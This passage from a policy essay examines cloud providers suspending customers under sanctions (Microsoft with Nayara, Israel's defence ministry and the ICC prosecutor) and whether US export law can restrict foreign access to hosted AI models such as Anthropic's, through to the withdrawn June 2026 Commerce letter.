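Nayara accused Microsoft of relying on a "unilateral interpretation" of EU law, according to WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025). Nayara's argument was reasonable, because EU sanctions generally bind European companies and business done in Europe, and Microsoft is an American company that was serving an Indian one. But Microsoft has European subsidiaries and data centres, so its lawyers had some reason to be careful.

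Microsoft restored all of Nayara's services on 30 July, just before the first hearing. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* reports that the judge recorded the immediate complaint as resolved, told Microsoft to deal with any further concerns and left Nayara free to return to court. Nayara called this a decision in its favour, but the court doesn't seem to have ruled on whether Microsoft was entitled to suspend the service. The sanctions were still in force, so Microsoft must have changed its reading of them or decided to accept the legal risk.

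| | Israel's defence ministry | ICC prosecutor | Nayara Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted it | Press investigation | US sanctions | EU sanctions |
| Who decided | Microsoft | Disputed: Microsoft or the court | Microsoft |
| Evidence of misuse | Journalists' sources and Microsoft's business records | None needed | None needed |
| What the customer lost | Some storage and AI services | One person's email | All Microsoft services, including access to stored data |
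| Who else it hurt | Nobody, as far as is known | Colleagues, who feared losing service too | The company's staff |
| How it ended | The ministry moved much of its work to competitors | Khan moved to Proton Mail | Microsoft restored service after Nayara sued |

Microsoft investigated for about six weeks before disabling a few of the Israeli ministry's subscriptions, but it cut off all of Nayara's services within ten days of the sanctions. This is probably because a company can be punished for reacting too slowly to sanctions but not for enforcing its own terms slowly. The risk of punishment gives companies a reason to cut off more than sanctions require, which lawyers call overcompliance. The Dutch government, which hosts the ICC, has been talking to the court's suppliers to prevent overcompliance.

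Nayara was the only one of the three to get its service back, and it could sue in its home country, where Microsoft does a lot of business. Khan's problem came from an American order, which an Indian or Dutch judge couldn't lift. If Anthropic suspended a company in Nairobi, that company would have to go to arbitration in San Francisco.

### Leaving Russia slowly

Russian companies got much more warning than Nayara. On 4 March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Microsoft suspended all new sales in Russia and promised to work "in lockstep" with the American, European and British governments. Amazon had less to withdraw. It had no data centres in Russia and a policy of not doing business with its government, and its biggest cloud customers there were companies based elsewhere, according to S&P Global.

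Many existing business customers in Russia kept their Microsoft cloud services for another two years. In December 2023 the EU banned the supply of certain business and design software, including cloud versions, to companies registered in Russia. Microsoft told customers they would lose these products and "any data stored in them" after 20 March 2024, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft suspends access to cloud services for Russian companies*. It then reportedly postponed the cut-off. The Moscow Times' *Microsoft blocks Russian corporate clients from cloud services, vendor says* (2024) reports that the shutdowns began in July and didn't affect individual customers.

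Russian companies had about seven months from the EU's decision to copy their files, while an Indian refiner had ten days at most. Softline, which distributed Microsoft's products in Russia, offered to move its customers to other software, including its own Russian products.

A long notice period protects employees and customers who have done nothing wrong, but it also gives the company being cut off time to find a replacement. That doesn't matter much if the supplier mainly wants to end its own involvement, but it could defeat the purpose of a restriction meant to prevent an imminent attack.

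### Microsoft's promises to Europe

On 30 April 2025, shortly before the report about Khan's email, Microsoft (2025) promised European customers that it would "promptly and vigorously contest" in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. It said it would write this promise into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, binding the parent company and all its subsidiaries. It also said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the right to use them if a court made it suspend operations there.

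A year later, *One year on* (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026) reported that the clause was in those contracts. Microsoft had also arranged for Delos Cloud, a German company, to help keep services running in a crisis. A board consisting only of European nationals now oversees Microsoft's European business.

These promises wouldn't clearly have helped any of the three customers:

- Nayara isn't in Europe.
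- The Israeli ministry's data was in the Netherlands, but Microsoft cut the ministry off by choice, and the promise covers only government orders.
- Khan worked in The Hague, but for an international court rather than a national government, and the sanctions named one person rather than Microsoft's European operations.

Ordinary companies don't get the binding clause either. But an order to stop all European operations would affect them too, and they'd benefit if Microsoft fought it.

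Microsoft can easily keep its promise to sue, because American law lets a company challenge its own government. Microsoft points out that it filed four lawsuits against the Obama administration. But a contract with Germany can't exempt Microsoft from American law. If it lost in an American court, or if the judge didn't pause the order during the case, it would have to comply or face penalties in the United States. In spring 2026, Anthropic asked an appeals court to suspend one of the Pentagon's designations, and the court refused.

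A German ministry could then sue Microsoft for breach of contract. It might win damages, but probably long after its staff had lost their email, and Microsoft would argue that the law had prevented it from keeping its promise. European governments could forbid Microsoft's European subsidiaries to obey the American order, as EU law already does for some US sanctions on Cuba and Iran. Microsoft would then have to break one law or the other. Charlie Maynard, another of the MPs who questioned Milward, thought it would obey the American order, because the US government has "a much bigger stick on Microsoft than anybody else".

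Milward replied that a company that "started willingly cutting off" its customers wouldn't stay in business for long. That's true, and it's a good reason to trust Microsoft's intentions. But Anthropic's customers lost both models in the June shutdown even though Anthropic took part unwillingly.

The Swiss backup is more useful than the lawsuit because Microsoft intends it for use "if we ever find ourselves losing", in Smith's words, quoted by Fortune. European partners who already hold the code and the right to use it could start without Microsoft's help, but they would need enough computers and engineers, and would soon have to write their own security updates.

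They'd also need time. CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* mentions recent statements that cloud services would keep running for at least six months after the US government triggered a "kill switch". Six months might be enough to move a ministry's documents. In June 2026, the worldwide shutdown came less than five hours after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic.

The backup may not cover AI models. Microsoft promised to store "our code", but models such as Claude belong to other companies, so there's presumably no copy of Claude in Switzerland. An order to Anthropic to stop serving foreigners also wouldn't be an order to Microsoft to suspend its European cloud. A ministry that rents Claude through Microsoft would be better protected by Microsoft's newer option of running some models offline on the customer's own computers, if those include the one it needs.

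### Applying this to AI providers

An AI provider can restrict a customer at least as precisely as Microsoft restricted the Israeli ministry, and it has better evidence of how the customer uses its service. Microsoft can store a recording on Azure without knowing what it is, but a hosted model has to process every request in readable form, so a classifier can check it. If an intelligence unit asked Claude to summarise a million intercepted calls, Anthropic would have a fair chance of noticing.

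That advantage disappears when the customer runs the model on its own network. Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude there, just as Microsoft can't see what customers do on their own servers. Large customers may also demand, with good reason, the kind of privacy they get from a cloud company. In both cases the provider will depend on journalists, its own staff and the customer's staff for evidence of abuse.

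Microsoft now lets employees report concerns about how customers use its technology, anonymously if they wish. AI providers could copy this cheaply, and the reporting channel would be more useful if they also decided in advance how to handle credible reports. Microsoft took about six weeks to investigate and act, which was probably quick for an inquiry by a law firm, but the customer needed only days to leave. A provider could suspend the part of the service under suspicion while it investigates, but it might punish an innocent customer over a false report. That risk is smaller if the suspension is narrow and short and the customer can respond to the accusation immediately.

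Switching providers is usually easier for an AI customer than it was for Unit 8200, which had thousands of terabytes to move. A program that sends questions to Claude can often send them to another model after fairly small changes, and the Beijing founder who lost access to Claude Code had a substitute within a weekend. Some customers will find it harder to switch, such as those that have spent months testing one model for medical work. But a provider that cuts off an army should expect it to use a competitor's model soon afterwards.

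Lawfare argues that companies' new power to limit state surveillance brings new responsibilities. Competition makes those harder to meet, because a government can look for a supplier willing to give up that power. Amazon and Google reportedly did so for Israel, and the Pentagon wanted something similar from Anthropic. Amazon and Google also sell Claude. Amazon revoked access in June when Anthropic asked it to, but a customer with a contract like Nimbus might argue that Amazon had no right to do so. Anthropic would need to settle that question with its cloud partners before it wanted to cut off a customer.

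## Does export law cover access to a running model?

An American company that mails a disc of software to Shanghai has exported the software. When someone in Shanghai uses a model running in Virginia, the software stays in Virginia and only the model's answers are sent abroad. In a June 2026 letter to Anthropic, Lutnick treated both as exports. The government withdrew the letter after 18 days, before any court had decided whether he was right.

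### What needs a licence

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers most US controls on products with both civilian and military uses, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Most American exports don't need a licence. An exporter first checks whether the item is on BIS's control list, where each entry has a code and a technical description. Whether a listed item needs a licence depends largely on its destination. A machine tool, for example, might need one for China but not for Canada.

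Other rules depend on who will use an item or what they will use it for, and some cover items that aren't on the list. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even to an office in Dubai, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). Anthropic adopted a similar ownership test for Claude almost two years later.

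Lutnick's letter covered Anthropic's foreign staff because of the deemed-export rule, which treats US permanent residents as Americans. So a French engineer with a green card could legally have kept using Fable in June, but a passport check would have blocked her.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that, before June, Commerce had used "is informed" letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before announcing a public rule. In August 2022, for example, officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia, and a public rule followed six weeks later. In April 2025, officials told Nvidia that it also needed a licence for the H20, a weaker chip it had designed for China.

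Those letters concerned a few products and destinations, and Nvidia could see from an order where the chips were supposed to go. Anthropic's letter covered every foreigner in the world, a scope that Just Security calls unprecedented.

### The two powers Lutnick cited

The licence requirement in Lutnick's letter also applied to moving either model between or within foreign countries, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It would last until BIS changed or withdrew it.

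Lutnick relied on 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this an odd basis for an order against all foreigners. Lutnick didn't explain which military intelligence work the models would help with.

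The Commerce Department could answer that the regulation covers diversion as well as direct sales. Chinese labs have used accounts that seemed to be in Singapore or Japan, so a sale to a friendly country carries some risk. But people can resell an Ohio account too, and the risk of diversion is a poor reason to cut off Britain's AI Security Institute.

His other authority was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the 2018 Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The wording helps Lutnick because one example it gives of an interim control is informing a person that they need a licence. However, it applies to technologies that the government has identified through a process involving several departments and public comment. In that process, the government must also consider what other countries are developing.

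In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), the four members of Congress who questioned Lutnick asked whether he had followed this process and, if not, what allowed him to skip it. Kessler later testified that no other department had reviewed the letter, which suggests that Lutnick hadn't followed the process. Following it would have required officials to consider that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could find the same software flaws as Fable.

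### Weights, answers or access

Both powers apply only to exports, so for either to cover Anthropic, it had to be exporting something. That could have been the model's weights, its answers or access to the model.

Rozenshtein thinks the weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But a customer in Paris never receives them. A control on weights would require Anthropic to get a licence before placing a copy in a French data centre, but the customer could still use a copy running in Virginia. The control would also affect foreign employees who work directly with the weights, possibly including researchers Anthropic needed to repair Fable's safeguards.

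Even the rule for employees may not cover model weights. Deemed exports include source code, the instructions a programmer writes, but not object code, the version a computer runs. Weights resemble object code in that a computer can use them but a person can't read them. According to the Harvard Law Review, though, giving someone the weights is probably a release of technology. BIS took the same view in 2025, when it listed some weights as technology rather than software.

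A model's answers are different because the user does receive them. Export rules define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Suppose Fable explained to someone in Moscow how to build a controlled hacking tool. Rozenshtein argues that the explanation could itself be "technology", and that it would then matter little whether a model or an engineer had written it.

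This theory could justify blocking certain answers. To justify withdrawing the whole model, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick restricted the models without mentioning particular answers or the controlled items those answers might help someone build.

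Amazon's jailbreak would also have been a weak example under the existing controls on hacking tools, which exempt technology shared to report a software flaw or respond to an attack. The exemption exists because security researchers would otherwise need a licence to warn a foreign company about a bug. Moussouris, the expert who called Fable's behaviour ordinary defensive work, had helped negotiate it internationally.

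Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes Lutnick as extending laws on transfers of technology to "the mere usage" of a model. The main obstacle to this reading is BIS's own earlier opinions. In 2009 BIS concluded that providing computing power through the cloud wasn't subject to its export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that, under BIS's position on software, a company could host a program on an American server and let foreigners use it, provided that they couldn't download it and didn't receive any code, licence key or controlled technology.

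An ordinary Claude customer seems to meet all of those conditions. The customer may receive code in an answer, but not the code that runs Claude. If an answer did contain controlled technology, only that answer would be an export, not other conversations with the model.

BIS also explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology isn't a release, because a release has to reveal something about the technology. A Brazilian analyst in Boston who asks Fable to shorten a report doesn't learn how Anthropic built Fable. More broadly, Hoefer says export rules are hard to apply here because they deal with separate transfers of an identifiable item, while a hosted model is available to everyone all the time.

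### The distillation argument

Commerce's best reply is probably that a lab can copy a model's abilities through distillation, so access might amount to a slow release of the technology.

Harvard Law Review compares distillation with reverse engineering. With a lot of work, a skilled programmer can reconstruct something like the source code from object code. The deemed-export rule still excludes object code, so it's hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model a release.

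The comparison works well for the analyst in Boston, but less well for Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of collecting Claude's answers in enormous numbers. At that scale, distillation is a practical possibility. Even so, Alibaba got material for training a different model with some of the same abilities, not Claude's weights. Export law would cover this only if it treated getting that material as a transfer of Claude's technology.

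The argument could support a rule against bulk collection by AI labs, but it doesn't justify requiring a licence for a customer who asks Fable ten questions.

### Does publishing a model take it outside the rules?

Export rules generally don't cover software that its developer has published without restricting redistribution (15 C.F.R. § 734.7). According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exception because anyone in a supported country could subscribe to Fable.

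That seems optimistic, because Anthropic had sold access to Fable but kept the weights secret and restricted who could use it. The exception fits an open-weight model much better.

The exception is awkward for a government worried about dangerous models, because it protects a developer that has given up all control of its model but probably not Anthropic, which could still block requests and close accounts. The distinction makes some sense, since a licence can't do much about a file already on thousands of computers. But the exception gives officials a reason to examine open-weight models before release.

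Lutnick had a reasonable case for controlling Fable's weights and a possible one for controlling some of its answers. He had a weak case for controlling all foreign access, the restriction that shut the models down.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic, sued the US government on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction. Its complaint called Fable, which had been on sale for three days, "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

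Legion argued that Lutnick had exceeded his powers. This was sensible because the 2018 Act exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that BIS acted outside its legal authority or violated the Constitution, but it has much less chance of winning by showing that BIS had poor evidence. The meaning of "export" could therefore matter more in court than whether Fable was dangerous.

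The government still treated access as an export when it relaxed the order. According to Axios, Lutnick wrote in a letter of 26 June that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" Mythos to approved organisations, and he also mentioned deemed exports. Those organisations were getting access to a hosted model, not a copy of its weights.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The dismissal left the legal question open. If Commerce sent the same kind of letter again, another company would have to start a new case, probably while its service was down.

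### The weights rule that BIS stopped enforcing

The Biden administration had tried to control model weights through a public regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule created an entry on BIS's list, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes it as a worldwide licensing system. Companies based in certain allied countries could receive weights under an exception. The rule's text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), required some of them to store the weights in a secure facility.

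It also contained a warning that cloud companies helping a customer from outside the allied group train a covered model should ask whether the customer planned to take the weights abroad. BIS was worried about the finished weights leaving the country, not about foreigners who only wanted to ask the model questions.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS did not formally remove the weights entry until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The entry was therefore still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Reviving it would have embarrassed the administration, which had said the rule would stifle innovation, and would not have stopped foreign customers from using a model hosted in America.

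### A bill on remote access

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS license remote use of controlled items and punish violations. This power would apply where use of an item could pose "a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

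Rozenshtein treats the bill as a sign that existing law doesn't cover remote access, since the House would otherwise have had little reason to pass it. That is fair evidence of how lawmakers understood the law, but it isn't conclusive, because legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency arguably already has.

The bill's supporters mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they aren't allowed to buy. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) calls such renting "a dangerous loophole". The bill could also cover hosted models, depending on what BIS puts on its list. PRIA's *S3519 119th Congress* summarises the Senate version as covering cloud access to listed items. Model weights are no longer on the list, so BIS would probably have to add them again before it could use the bill to restrict access to a model like Fable.

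The bill was still waiting in the Senate in late June. Tim Scott, who chairs the committee responsible for it, has since backed other restrictions. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December he agreed to add three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. The main one would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

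### The November rule on rented chips

BIS dealt with part of the same problem in November without waiting for Congress. BIS (2026) described its new rule as addressing remote access to advanced chips and servers, but the licence requirement applies when someone ships or transfers the chips. It covers data centres that serve companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo, if the exporter knows about the planned use.

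A data centre can provide such companies with up to 12 million units of "total processing performance" before the rule applies. This is a chip's speed multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. About 760 H100s reach the limit.

Splitting the chips between several buildings doesn't necessarily keep an operator under the limit, because BIS adds together data centres that are networked to work as one. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Operators that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

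A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia is clearly the kind of customer BIS had in mind. If the same company sends questions to Claude running in Virginia, the rule doesn't seem to apply, because the chips haven't left the United States. The answer is less clear if Claude is running in Malaysia, because the data centre would be using its chips to answer a Chinese company's questions, and that could perhaps count towards the limit. An AI provider with computers abroad should probably ask BIS before assuming that this use doesn't count.

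The table compares how far the four American measures reach.

| Measure | Status | Chips | Weights | Use of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Unenforced from May 2025, mostly removed in November 2026 | Yes | Yes, for some closed models | No |
| Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Withdrawn on 30 June | No | Yes | Yes, as Commerce applied it |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House in January 2026 | Yes, including remote use | Only if BIS lists them | Possibly, if BIS lists the model |
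| Remote computing rule, November 2026 | In force | Yes, including some remote use abroad | No | Not directly |

In October 2026, China published draft controls of its own on the weights of frontier models, in Announcement No. 48. Such controls could stop the ministry in Jakarta that runs a downloaded Chinese model from getting the next version. A control limited to weights would still let DeepSeek run its models for foreign users on its own servers.

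### What happened with encryption

The United States has tried to keep powerful software from foreigners before. In the early 1990s it regulated strong encryption as a munition, so Netscape offered one version of its web browser with strong encryption for Americans and another with weak encryption for everyone else. The weak version used 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion combinations. In 1995 a French researcher broke one of these keys in about eight days using his institute's computers.

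President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export control list in 1996. The new rules treated posting encryption software online as an export unless the website took precautions, such as checking that the requesting computer was in the United States. Commerce had to write this early form of geofencing into the rules because a download would otherwise have been hard to classify.

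The rules required permission to send encryption code abroad on a disc, but not on paper. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, had its source code published as a book, so people could legally take it abroad, scan the pages and rebuild the program.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, challenged the export controls as a violation of free speech. An appeals court panel agreed with him in 1999, but the court withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case. In January 2000 the government relaxed the rules and let people post publicly available source code after notifying officials. By then foreign companies were also selling strong encryption, and American companies had complained for years about losing sales to them.

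Hoefer correctly concludes from this period that the government can control intangible code, but the controls became difficult to defend once foreigners could get similar products elsewhere. The controls also dealt mostly with copies of software and the knowledge needed to build it, so they offer little support for treating a query sent to somebody else's computer as an export.

### What sanctions leave open

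US sanctions can cover services more easily than export controls can. The Harvard Law Review notes that the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain "cloud-based services". Those sanctions were issued under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which is separate from export control law.

The president's emergency economic powers have a limit that the 2018 export act lacks. Under the Berman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1988, the president can't use them to block trade in "informational materials" such as books and films. In 2020 federal judges relied on the amendment when they stopped the Commerce Department from restricting TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app.

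Legion made a similar argument about Fable, but the argument would have faced two difficulties. The amendment doesn't apply to the export act, which Lutnick had cited. The Treasury also reads the amendment as protecting works that already exist, such as a finished novel, but not works made to order. Claude writes each answer after the customer asks for it.

The Treasury has also made exceptions for internet services. Since 2010 it has let American companies provide some of them to people in Iran, and in September 2022, during mass protests there, it expanded the permission to include more social media, video calls and cloud services. It reasoned that cutting ordinary Iranians off would help their government isolate them. The permission doesn't clearly cover chatbots, which answer questions rather than connect people, and it doesn't require any company to offer its services.

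Lutnick could have used the same approach in June by issuing a general licence, which anyone who meets its conditions can use without applying. It could have covered allied governments, companies repairing their own software, or Anthropic's foreign employees. Instead, according to HEAL Security, he required "an individually validated export license". That requirement might suit a company selling one machine to one factory, but it amounts to a ban on a product that anyone can subscribe to.
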